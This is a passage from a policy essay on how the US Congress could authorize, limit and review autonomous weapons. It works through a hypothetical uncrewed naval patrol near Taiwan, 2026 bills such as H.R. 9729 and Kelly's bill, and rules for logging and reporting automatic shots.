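Congress has also considered authorizing a much larger war in advance, and once did. In 1954 President Eisenhower told his advisers that defending Taiwan would require Congress's approval "since it would be war", and that acting without it could be grounds for impeachment. As Anderson recounts, Congress passed the Formosa Resolution in 1955, which let him use the armed forces "as he deems necessary" to protect Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands from armed attack. Eisenhower and his advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons in a war there, which suggests how much they thought the resolution allowed. Congress repealed the resolution in 1974.

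The *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2023), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Rick Scott of Florida, would restore much of this authority. Scott had backed earlier versions since 2020. The 2021 version never got out of committee, and in 2022 he tried to add the measure to that year's defense bill (Congressional Record, 2022).

The bill would let the president use force to protect Taiwan against three dangers: a direct attack by China's military on Taiwan's, the seizure of territory Taiwan governs, and the killing or imminent killing of Taiwanese soldiers or civilians. The third condition is the loosest; a president could argue that it was met if a Chinese coast guard cutter rammed a Taiwanese fishing boat and a sailor drowned.

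The bill may also allow force before any of these dangers occurs, because it permits force "to secure and protect Taiwan against" them. Unlike Section 1642, which requires named officials to find that a campaign is under way, the Taiwan bill doesn't require anyone to certify that an attack has begun. A president could therefore more easily use it to justify activating a swarm in advance.

| | Formosa Resolution (1955) | Section 1642 (2018) | Taiwan bill (2023) |
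|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required before force | President deems force necessary | President and secretary find a campaign of attacks | President finds force necessary and appropriate |
| Limit on where US forces may act | None | Foreign cyberspace | None |
| Limit on effects | None | "Appropriate and proportional" | None beyond the president's judgment |
| Expiry | When the president reports the area secure | None | Five years |
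| Hard stop after the first exchange | None | None | None |

The five-year expiry is an improvement on 1955 because supporters would have to win a new vote to keep the authority, but five years is still long. If Congress had passed the bill in early 2023, the authorization would have lasted until early 2028, spanning two House elections and one presidential election. Members might have approved it with a different president in mind from the one who used it.

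### Arguments over promising war

The case for a promise rests on deterrence. Lawfare's *Taiwan, “Strategic Clarity” and the War Powers* argues that China will doubt a president's threat to fight if it thinks Congress might not support the war. Eisenhower believed the Korean War had begun because the communist states misread American intentions, and he wanted the Formosa Resolution to prevent a similar mistake. There is also a constitutional argument. Just Security's *Unilateral Use of Force in the “National Interest”* quotes Elaine Luria, then a Democratic representative from Virginia, who wrote that a president has "no legal authority" to defend Taiwan by force unless Congress expressly grants it.

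Opponents think a promise to defend Taiwan could lead to war. Bonnie Glaser, a Taiwan specialist quoted in Lawfare, warned that a clear American commitment might embolden supporters of formal independence there and provoke a Chinese attack. The National Interest's *The President’s Hands Should Remain Tied on Taiwan* adds that Luria's proposal would further weaken Congress's war powers. Anderson thinks the risk of provocation is easy to overstate, since the United States already moves forces and strengthens alliances in the region to counter China. He worries more about a failed vote in Congress, which would weaken both the threat to fight and any later claim that the president could act alone.

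Lawfare favors a nonbinding resolution stating that Congress supports Taiwan's defense, like one both chambers passed during the 1996 missile crisis. This might reassure Taiwan without provoking China as much as a war authorization would. But such a resolution gives nobody legal authority to fire, so it would do little for weapons that may have to act before Congress can meet again.

The deterrence argument also favors a broad authorization, but automated weapons need narrow rules to be safe. A vague promise to defend Taiwan may worry Beijing because it leaves the president free to choose the response. Giving an autonomous swarm the same freedom would be reckless. Congress could resolve this by giving the president broad authority to defend Taiwan and separately limiting which weapons may fire without a new order.

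For now, members of Congress are more willing to pay for weapons than to commit to fighting a war. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 for a defense bill with up to $1 billion for Taiwan's self-defense, including joint work on uncrewed systems, according to the Taipei Times article *US House approves Taiwan defense bill* (2026).

### Votes on troops in other countries

Many parliaments have a firmer right than Congress to vote before a military operation. Deeks, relying mostly on a 2005 survey, lists Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and several others as requiring approval before their governments send troops abroad. France and Britain do not require prior approval. The French government must inform parliament within three days of intervening abroad and needs a vote only to continue past four months. The British government acknowledged in 2011 that the House of Commons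 expected a debate first, except in an emergency. The Commons rejected military action in Syria in 2013, but the government carried out airstrikes there in 2018 without consulting it.

Even the stricter systems make exceptions for emergencies. Germany's government may act alone when danger is imminent, but must then promptly ask parliament to approve. Japan's prime minister may likewise order forces into action when there is no time to wait for the legislature. An automated shot will nearly always look like an emergency at the moment the weapon fires, so the exception could cover most of what the patrol does.

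These rules also focus on sending soldiers. Under German law, the test is whether soldiers are taking part in an armed operation or are likely to. A government that sent out ten uncrewed boats, supervised by officers at home, could argue that it had sent nobody abroad. Parliaments could prevent that argument by requiring a vote on any deployment of weapons that can fire by themselves.

The parliamentary mandate may be the most useful model. In Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, parliament can approve a mission's purpose, operational guidelines and duration as well as the deployment itself. A mandate for an uncrewed patrol could include the limits programmed into the patrol's software.

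### A clause for the patrol

For the patrol in the strait, Congress might write something like this:

1. For 90 days, the Navy may keep up to ten armed uncrewed boats in the area on the attached map, which comes no closer than 15 nautical miles to the far shore.
2. A boat may fire without a person's approval at a missile, torpedo or drone that is heading for an American vessel.
3. A boat may fire without a person's approval at a craft that could have people aboard only while that craft is shooting at a crewed American ship.
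4. After one boat has fired under line 3, no boat may do so again until the secretary of defense has reviewed the incident and signed a new order.
5. The boats may not fire without a person's approval at anything on land, in port or outside the area.
6. No other law or order lets these boats fire without a person's approval. Crewed ships keep their right of self-defense.

The clause doesn't name an adversary because a boat can detect an incoming missile more reliably than it can identify a craft's nationality. The clause is specific enough that the Supreme Court would probably accept the delegation.

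In the false alarm on the nineteenth night, the approaching craft isn't shooting at anyone, so the boat may warn it, turn away and alert an officer, but may not fire by itself. A different false alarm could still kill people. If smugglers shot at each other near an American destroyer, the software might classify their gunfire as an attack on the ship. One boat would then sink one craft, and line 4 would stop the rest.

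Jamming could defeat that limit, because boats that cannot communicate with one another might each fire once. The Navy could prevent this by giving only one boat at a time the ability to fire under line 3. This might leave the wrong boat armed during an attack, but it would preserve the limit Congress approved.

Suppose forces on the far shore really do attack, launching three missiles at the destroyer and sending two gunboats after it. The uncrewed boats may intercept every missile, and one of them may fire at a gunboat. The destroyer's captain can deal with the other gunboat. If the gunboats attack only the uncrewed boats, and those boats cannot reach an officer, the Navy could lose all ten of them but no sailors. The president would have to decide separately whether to strike the gunboats' home port, and would have time to ask Congress.

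The clause works worst in a slow escalation. In the second week, fishermen cut the patrol's sensor cables. In the fourth, a coast guard cutter rams one of the patrol boats. The Navy sends a destroyer to protect the others, and in the eighth week the cutter fires toward the destroyer. A patrol boat then fires at the cutter and kills several of its crew. Every step complies with the clause, but the destroyer's arrival changes the effect of what Congress approved, because line 3 hardly mattered while no crewed ship was nearby and now could start a war.

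Congress could fix this by adding a seventh line that ends the authority in line 3 when the Navy adds a crewed warship to the patrol or when anyone on either side dies, unless Congress votes to extend the authority. Because it would end automatically, Congress would not need the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids. Anderson's 24-hour procedure would suit that vote.

### Is advance consent a blank check?

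The historical record supports critics of standing authorizations. According to Lawfare, the Formosa Resolution served as a model for the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which presidents used to fight the Vietnam War. Anderson notes that presidents also stretched the 2001 and 2002 authorizations to cover operations that the texts did not clearly provide for. A president might likewise use an authorization that members approved for a small patrol to fight a large conflict.

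One reply is that Congress's silence already serves as open-ended authorization. As *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* explains, Congress rarely legislates limits on force, and the executive branch cites past operations as evidence that Congress has tacitly accepted them. Singh similarly argues that by funding nuclear weapons without restricting the president's decisions, Congress has implicitly conceded that they are another instrument for waging war. If Congress buys armed boats without saying when they may fire, a later president could make the same argument about the boats.

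Waxman argues in *Cyberattacks and the Constitution* that much of the president's freedom in cyber operations comes from Congress's delegation or acquiescence. If so, Congress can take some of it back by legislating. He also thinks that few cyberattacks are exercises of war powers, so lawmakers who focus on whether Congress approved a "war" may miss better ways to control cyberattacks.

Silence from Congress is not neutral, but it can restrain a president more than consent does. A president who acts without a statute has to defend a disputed claim of power, and doubts among government lawyers may delay or shrink an operation. An authorization removes those doubts, so a vague one could leave Congress with less control than it had before.

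Whether the patrol's clause would restrain a president depends mainly on line 6, which forbids automatic fire outside the stated conditions. Without it, a president could use the clause when convenient and otherwise rely on constitutional powers, as section 1642 seems to allow. Presidents have often obeyed limits they disputed, so a prohibition would probably have some effect.

Getting a president to sign it would be harder. A standalone bill would face a veto, which Congress can rarely override. Lawmakers would have a better chance by putting the clause in the bill that funds the boats, because a president who wanted the weapons would then have to accept the limits too.

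## What limits on autonomous force are legislators now writing?

The main bills on autonomous weapons that members of Congress introduced in 2026 mostly write parts of the Pentagon's policy on human judgment into law and add new conditions. They are not standing authorizations like the clause for the patrol. They would make the policy harder to withdraw, but they would do more to regulate individual strikes than to settle who may start a fight.

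### A policy the secretary can rewrite

The policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and its last update on the public record was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It binds officers and program managers as any lawful order does, but it is not a statute. A defense secretary can therefore rewrite it without a vote in Congress and only has to notify the defense committees afterwards.

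There is a reasonable case for leaving it that way, because autonomous weapons change quickly and the yearly reviews that President Trump ordered in June could correct an outdated definition sooner than Congress could. But those reviews could also loosen the rules a little each year. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Trump told the Pentagon in his memorandum to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A hurried department might well treat a review by three senior officials as one of those barriers.

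A statute would protect the policy only as far as the statute's words have a settled meaning. The Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. If Congress copies the phrase into law without defining it, the department will still decide what is appropriate.

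### The bills and where they stand

The broadest House proposal is H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on July 16 with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and two other Democrats. The House referred it to the Armed Services Committee, and it does not appear to have had a vote since.

A month earlier, Barrett had offered a milder proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), for the House version of the annual defense act. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. In the Senate, Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4.

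| | H.R. 9729 | Barrett's amendment | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | A commander or operator whom the Pentagon can name | Someone exercising "appropriate" judgment | A commander or operator; the Pentagon's head of weapons testing must also certify some weapons |
| When | On deciding to use the system for a lethal purpose; for five years, also when checking targets | Not specified | Before fielding, and during the mission where practicable |
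| Which weapons | Autonomous and AI-enabled systems that use force | Autonomous weapons using "offensive lethal force" | Autonomous weapons and military AI; certification only for weapons that can fight unsupervised |
| Exceptions | Missile defenses and other defenses against incoming weapons | All defensive force | Does not prohibit interceptors that people supervise |
| Waiver | None | The secretary, for an imminent threat to national security | None |
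| On breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty, but the Pentagon may not field an uncertified weapon |

The defense act has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year. MeriTalk reports that in June the House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own 18 to 9. The Senate committee's text includes an amendment from Kelly based on the same idea as the bill. Kelly still voted against the whole measure, citing its cost and the way Trump had gone to war with Iran without Congress.

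The Senate version then stalled when the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up on July 23, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. It is unconfirmed whether the full House has passed its own version, H.R. 8800. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to a tracker of floor amendments but not to a text agreed with the Senate, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026.

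### What counts as a human decision in H.R. 9729

H.R. 9729 would require the secretary of defense to set procedures that identify each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating a use of force that involves these systems. The procedures would also have to provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when someone decides to use a system for an intentionally lethal purpose. For the first five years, the secretary would have to require a commander or operator to check any target against a second source, or against data that AI did not generate alone.

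The second duty is loose because the word "or" lets oversight alone satisfy it. An officer ashore who watches the patrol on a screen arguably provides oversight without approving anything. The duty also applies to a decision to "use such a system", which the Navy could take to mean the decision to activate the boats on the first day. The Navy might also argue that firing to stop a craft does not have an intentionally lethal purpose, even if people aboard are likely to die.

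Checking targets would be a much bigger change. If a person has to verify each craft before a boat fires, perhaps by looking through the boat's camera, the boats are no longer really autonomous weapons. Outside its exemptions, the bill would come close to suspending autonomous fire for five years. Pentagon lawyers might try to avoid this by reading "any target" as a type of target that a commander verifies in advance, but that is a strained reading of a rule about checking what the software reports.

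The duty to check targets would expire after five years, leaving only the looser duties. It is odd to make the strictest safeguard temporary, because people could become even less inclined to question the software as it improves. The sponsors may expect the software to be more reliable by the time the duty expires.

### How wide is the exemption for defenses?

H.R. 9729 would exempt any "United States missile defense system", as *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) reported. The bill would also exempt any other defense designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its armed forces.

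The bill exempts missile defense systems regardless of what they shoot at. Its rules would therefore not have applied when a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003, and they would not apply if an Aegis ship in automatic mode shot down an airliner.

The exemption for other defenses could cover the patrol. A small boat full of explosives is a weapon, so a gun designed to stop such boats would probably qualify. The exemption seems to depend on what the gun is for rather than what it hits, so a mistaken shot at a fishing vessel might be exempt too. On an aggressive reading, a gunboat or launcher that has just fired is also a "weapon" used against Americans, so the exemption would cover some counterattacks as well as interceptions.

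Exempting defenses therefore leaves open one of the main ways force could begin without anyone deciding to use it. The danger comes mostly from shots at aircraft and boats with people aboard, rather than at real missiles.

Congress could close most of this gap by exempting particular shots instead of whole systems. It might let a weapon fire without human oversight at a missile, torpedo or drone heading for American forces, and apply the bill to all other shots. This would weaken defenses only slightly in real emergencies, because an officer has more time to judge a fast boat than a missile.

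Barrett's amendment has a much larger gap because it covers only "offensive" force and does not define the word. The patrol fires only in what its orders treat as self-defense, so the amendment would not affect it. A limit on offensive force would also do little to restrict larger attacks if the military could call them self-defense, as it did with its strikes on Iranian ports in May.

Kelly's bill has a narrower exception for defensive weapons. It covers weapons that intercept incoming threats "where human supervision remains part of the operational design", so it would not cover an interceptor that nobody can supervise.

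### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's text is part of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the defense act. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and takes substantial parts from Kelly's bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would require the department to ensure that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and to design and use weapons so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

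The committee goes further than the directive by listing features that these systems must have. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must have a fail-safe that allows manual control. The text would also write the directive's review process into law. If the law includes the directive's exemption for systems that defend uncrewed vessels, the patrol could still avoid senior review.

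Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The measure is less strict than the headline makes it sound. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapon that selects its own targets would remain lawful if the human judgment in its design, orders and activation counted as appropriate.

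Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility in more detail. A commander or operator must be able to understand the setting in which the weapon works, supervise and stop it, and ensure that it complies with the law. But the bill requires the ability to supervise and stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a contractor who builds a weapon that cannot be recalled could argue that the requirement does not apply. Most of the bill's design rules also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

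Kelly would require fail-safes that "enable manual control" of a weapon when an enemy jams it, where the design makes this appropriate. That may work for a vehicle with soldiers beside it, but an officer ashore can't take control of a boat whose radio link is jammed. A useful fail-safe for the patrol would have to work without an order, for instance by making the boats withdraw.

The certification rule is the strongest part of Kelly's bill. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that can select and engage targets unsupervised, its director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify that the weapon is reliable and allows for human responsibility. Independent testers would first have to try to jam and deceive it. The Pentagon would have to test the weapon again after a significant software update or a change in its operating environment, so moving the patrol from empty ocean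 to a busy strait could require new tests.

The testing office might not have enough staff for this. The Senate committee also gives it a large role, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress accepts the cut, either certification will take a long time or the tests will become superficial.

The House committee's version appears to be weaker. It requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Updating the policy wouldn't necessarily make it stricter, and Trump has already ordered an update.

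Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering semi-autonomous weapons matters because an officer who accepts a target from software may have selected it in name only. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* includes a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The Senate committee would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it did not adopt the targeting ban.

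### The case for a legal minimum

Supporters of these bills want minimum limits that a secretary cannot remove. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions that make it most dangerous. Jamming is the clearest example, because a weapon that can fight without a radio link keeps working when jammed, but nobody can stop it after a mistake. The group adds that older systems such as Aegis follow rules that engineers can trace, while trained models can fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings.

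It also wants Congress to act before the military buys the weapons in large numbers. Programs gain defenders once they are funded, and commanders come to depend on the weapons they have. Vincent reports that the Pentagon is already setting deadlines for its Autonomous Warfare Command.

The group's most specific proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but the patrol's fast boat takes about 30 times as long to arrive. A fixed minimum could also become the normal time allowed, even when an officer has two minutes. The drone-strike experiment suggested that extra seconds help little if the officer has no evidence besides the machine's answer. The second source that H.R. 9729 requires would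 probably help more.

Public opinion seems to favor some limit. The group's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* cites a poll in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. But the alternative in the question was leaving such decisions entirely to AI, which few people propose, so the result doesn't show whether the public would want a sailor to approve every shot at incoming missiles.

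On October 22, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which called for robust guardrails in the defense act. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's work leaves important gaps in protecting civilians.

### Slower weapons and empty approvals

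The main criticism of H.R. 9729 is that the Pentagon might implement it as a rigid requirement for last-second approval. Wesley and Poynton warn in Small Wars Journal that this could lead to more American and civilian deaths and weaken deterrence, particularly if adversaries accept no similar limits. They acknowledge that the bill's wording doesn't require last-second approval, since it allows judgment at different points in the chain of command.

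They also argue that if Congress exempts defenses because some engagements are too fast for human approval, it has to decide which other missions can rely on limits that commanders set beforehand. They would require the closest human review for weapons that operate among civilians or select people as targets, and allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a limited area. This approach is more sensible than one rule for every weapon.

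But their standard, like their tank example, leaves out whether the country is at war, so ten boats watching for gunboats in a marked area of sea might qualify for considerable autonomy even in peacetime.

Supporters of the bill worry about empty approvals too. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the advocacy group Win Without War listed "rubber-stamp approvals" among the ways these systems can fail. Both sides therefore agree that hurried approval is a weak safeguard. Critics conclude that people should make the decision earlier, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to give them more time and better information at the final approval. Congress could require both, because a commander can set limits in advance and still have an officer check a doubtful craft later.

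The Pentagon already has a policy on human judgment, and its leaders treat the adoption of AI as a race. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes this approach, quotes Hegseth's call for "wartime speed" and says the department considers delay worse than unresolved safety problems. Delay may be worse when the Navy needs a drone for a war next year, but this is a less convincing argument against a statute, since a law that requires a named commander and a working off switch need not delay a weapon that already has both.

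The administration is also divided over unlimited autonomy. In May, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." His statement leaves open whether a human could make that decision two weeks before the shot.

### A lawful strike can still start a war

Suppose H.R. 9729 is law and everyone obeys it. A named commander has activated the patrol, and an officer ashore is watching. A gunboat from the far shore aims at one of the patrol's boats. The officer checks the software's report against the camera image, finds it correct, and lets the boat sink the gunboat. The strike complies with all three of the bill's duties, but it may be the first shot between two countries, and nobody above the watch officer had to consider that risk that night.

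The conventional-weapons rules in these proposals cover strikes, helping ensure that a weapon works, that it hits the right target and that someone is responsible for it. A rule about starting a conflict would require approval from someone with the power to commit the country to a fight. The Senate committee's nuclear ban is the closest to such a rule, because a nuclear launch could start a war or transform one. But it only prevents AI from making the launch decision and doesn't specify which human may make it.

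Lawmakers can easily overlook the difference. The bill that Coons and Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) would sort autonomous weapons by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to the department's own personnel and to noncombatant civilians. An uncrewed boat that sinks a foreign gunboat harms neither group directly, so it might need little human judgment under that test, even if the attack started a war. Congress could add the risk of armed conflict with another state as a third criterion.

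H.R. 9729 would also need only a small change, because it already requires the Pentagon to identify who authorizes each use of force. Congress could add that, outside hostilities it has approved, only the president or a Senate-confirmed civilian may authorize an autonomous weapon to fire on a vessel or aircraft with people aboard. An exception for protecting crewed ships from an actual attack would preserve unit self-defense. A fleet commander's standing orders would then no longer be enough to authorize other such attacks, though Congress would still not vote on them.

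Enforcement would still be weak. If the secretary turned the new rules into regulations, the military could court-martial an officer who broke them. If the secretary never issued the regulations, Congress could hold hearings and cut budgets, but none of the three proposals in the table would penalize any official. Another provision of the same Senate bill limits the Air Force secretary's travel funds until lawmakers receive a briefing about a laboratory project. Congress could likewise withhold the money to operate autonomous weapons near a rival's forces until the secretary has issued the rules.

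## How can force that no human triggered be reported and reviewed?

After a captain fires on another state's vessel, investigators can ask the captain why. If the patrol's autonomous boat fired without anyone choosing to, they could only examine its records and question the people who prepared it. Congress could review the shot properly only if engineers had built the boat to record what investigators would need, so lawmakers would have to require those records before the patrol sailed.

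### What the logs must record

| Question for the review | Record that could answer it | What may still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What did the boat sense? | Raw radar data, camera video and radio traffic, with times | What lay outside the sensors' view |
| Which rule did it apply? | Software version, the result of each test and the limit used | Why a trained model gave the score it did |
| Who set the limits? | Signed change records, with reasons and test results | Whether the person who signed understood them |
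| Who activated the boat? | The order, its expiry time and the intelligence available then | What the officer expected the boat to do |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | State of the radio link, a copy of the supervisor's screen and every command sent | Whether the supervisor had time to judge |

Raw data matters because the system may have processed it wrongly. In 2003 a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and a log of the crew's display would have contained the same error. Recorded data can also correct human memory. The USS Vincennes's recordings showed that the airliner it shot down had been climbing, not descending, as some of the crew remembered.

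Storing the video would be easy. At one megabit per second, each boat's video takes up about 11 gigabytes a day, so nineteen days from ten boats would take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Raw radar data needs far more space, but each boat could overwrite its data every hour and save the last hour whenever the boat fires. Recovering the data from a sunken boat is harder. Some merchant ships carry recorders in capsules that float free, and the Navy could use encrypted versions.

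The boats should also record encounters in which they nearly fired. Those records could reveal a bad rule before it kills anyone, and show afterwards whether officers had a chance to notice it.

Deeks expects autonomous cyber exchanges to be harder to review than this. Experts would have to reconstruct what two programs did to each other and explain it to legislators, and there would be no war zone where journalists could talk to troops.

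### Where trained models resist explanation

If the Navy keeps an exact copy of a trained model and the data it received, investigators can usually replay the encounter. They can then rerun it with the craft moving one meter per second slower, or turned by five degrees, and see whether the model still classifies the craft as hostile. This identifies changes that would have prevented the shot. It doesn't establish what pattern the model learned from its training data, or whether that pattern has anything to do with hostile intent.

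Asking the model to explain itself may not help, because the explanation may be made up. Deeks makes this point in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name. Her interviewer replied that people also give false reasons for their actions, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can at least keep questioning an official whose answers seem unreasonable.

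Fixed rules are easier to review, but programmers still have to make choices when they turn them into code. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups with different instructions, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offenses close together were one violation or two. The patrol's engineers would face similar choices. If a craft briefly reached 15 meters per second on a wave, the software would classify it as hostile if it tested each radar reading, but as harmless if it averaged speed over ten seconds. Investigators would need a record of who made that choice and why.

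### What the Pentagon must report today

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". This means an operation intended to cause a cyber effect against a terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also rate medium or high on at least one listed measure, such as the probability of political retaliation, but the secretary can choose to report operations that rate lower.

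This fits automatic operations poorly, because the retaliation rating comes from an assessment in the operation's plan, and an automatic counterattack may have no plan of its own. Officials may have assessed the program months earlier, without knowing whom it would strike. The section also covers operations that turn out to cause medium or high collateral effects, so some misjudged attacks would still be reported to Congress. Section 396 also requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a legally approved cyber weapon, whatever the risk rating. Both sections exempt covert action, which the executive reports separately to the intelligence committees.

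Preparations for a cyberattack can also fall outside the 48-hour notice requirement. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change oversight of operations that prepare networks for a later attack, though Congress has since amended the section's definition. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings on military cyber activities, including clandestine ones. Deeks suggests that legislators ask where operators have positioned themselves for future operations, because this is one of the few things Congress can examine before a fast exchange begins.

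None of these cyber provisions covers gunfire. Section 130f of title 10 is the part of the U.S. Code most likely to cover the patrol. It requires the same 48-hour notice for certain operations, including those "in self-defense". The Navy might argue that one shot is not an operation, or that the operation is the whole patrol, so the 48 hours would start only when the boats return. Even if the Navy accepted that it had to give notice, one sentence reporting that a Navy vessel had fired in self-defense might be enough, because the section doesn't specify what the notice must contain. The notice might not have to mention that nobody had chosen to fire.

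Other reports concern weapons and policy. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023), the 30-day notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 is given as a briefing. The Congressional Research Service adds that it must explain the reasons for the change. Under the law reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, Congress must receive notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* reproduces a law that requires an annual report through 2029 listing the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused or granted a waiver, and those still under review.

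Congress could learn from these reports that a weapon exists, but the reports don't have to include how often it fired or whom it hit by mistake. The patrol might not even appear in the annual report if its boats fall into an exempt category. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, so the agency's armed boats could also be missing from the report.

### Why 48 hours is a long time

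If each side responds every 15 seconds, each could respond 11,520 times in 48 hours. Real boats would run out of ammunition within minutes, but programs attacking each other's networks might be able to continue. Deeks warns that two states could escalate significantly before the notice is due, particularly if they use autonomous systems without good safeguards.

A shorter deadline would not let Congress stop the first exchange either, but it could matter for the decision people make next. If leaders had most of a day to decide whether to retaliate, as President Trump did after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, a notice due within six hours would arrive before any strike, but one due within 48 hours could arrive a day after it.

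But early reports are often wrong. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Pentagon first said the plane had been descending and was outside the commercial air corridor, but its own investigation later found that both claims were wrong. The six-hour notice should therefore state only where a weapon fired, whether anyone approved the shot and whether the weapon is still active. The Navy could send the logs and its explanation later.

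### Secrecy around an opaque machine

Deeks calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box". The outer box, secrecy, keeps the public, most members of Congress and many officials from knowing what the military does. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning may be unclear even to the people who built it. Someone who gets past the secrecy may therefore find that officials cannot explain what happened.

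An agency that doesn't fully understand its own system can mislead overseers without lying. In 2013 the director of national intelligence disclosed that the National Security Agency had broken court orders on its bulk collection of phone records. The director said the agency had unintentionally misdescribed the program to the surveillance court because parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how the complex system worked. Deeks concludes that legislators would struggle even more with highly autonomous cyber tools.

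Lawmakers already struggle to learn how the military uses AI. During the war with Iran, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* described their lack of information about military AI in that war. In March, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released letters asking AI companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon. The companies' answers may show what the military bought, but a supplier may not know how commanders used it. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a hearing in Washington where critics worried about the speed of AI targeting.

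### Who could look inside

Deeks would begin with the staff who advise legislators. She suggests training courses in machine learning and money to hire experts. She would also let legislators or their staff watch the tests the military runs before it decides to trust a system. Some parliaments have very little money for such work. Hungary's defense committee, for example, had a budget of 4,000 euros in 2004, too little to examine even one weapon.

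Deeks also proposes an independent commission of experts with security clearances, which could report to Congress in full and to the public in unclassified form. Her models are the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of her book, supports such a body but says the American board would need a much broader mission and more resources. It would also need protection from the president it oversees. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving too few for a quorum. Congress could place a new commission in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office. There it could investigate and report, but it could not order the Navy to stop using a weapon.

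Deeks would have the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, as well as the armed services committees, receive the 48-hour reports on cyber operations against the four states named in section 1642. The same change would make sense for reports on the patrol, because the armed services committees know the most about weapons, but the foreign affairs committees are more likely to ask how the country on the far shore will react. *The Double Black Box*, Deeks's article in Just Security, also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff.

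Deeks's proposals for review before deployment may be the most useful. Software can decide in seconds, too fast for diplomats and civilian lawyers to take part, but they can examine its rules months earlier. Deeks notes that the Pentagon's usual weapons reviews include no lawyers from outside the military. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Congress could require the president to hear from several agencies before deciding whether to approve the use of the highest-risk systems, and to notify Congress of any approval, much as the law does for covert action. Such a review can be slow, as the Obama administration's process for cyber operations was, but a delay of a few weeks matters much less before a patrol than during an attack.

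Patel objects that such notices suit separate events, while AI systems may run all day and produce many results. For the patrol, Congress could define the events itself, for example by requiring a notice for every shot fired without human approval and a weekly summary of near misses and lost radio links. Software that only advises commanders would be harder to cover, because its influence on a decision can't be tied to a single moment.

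### Reviewing the nineteenth night

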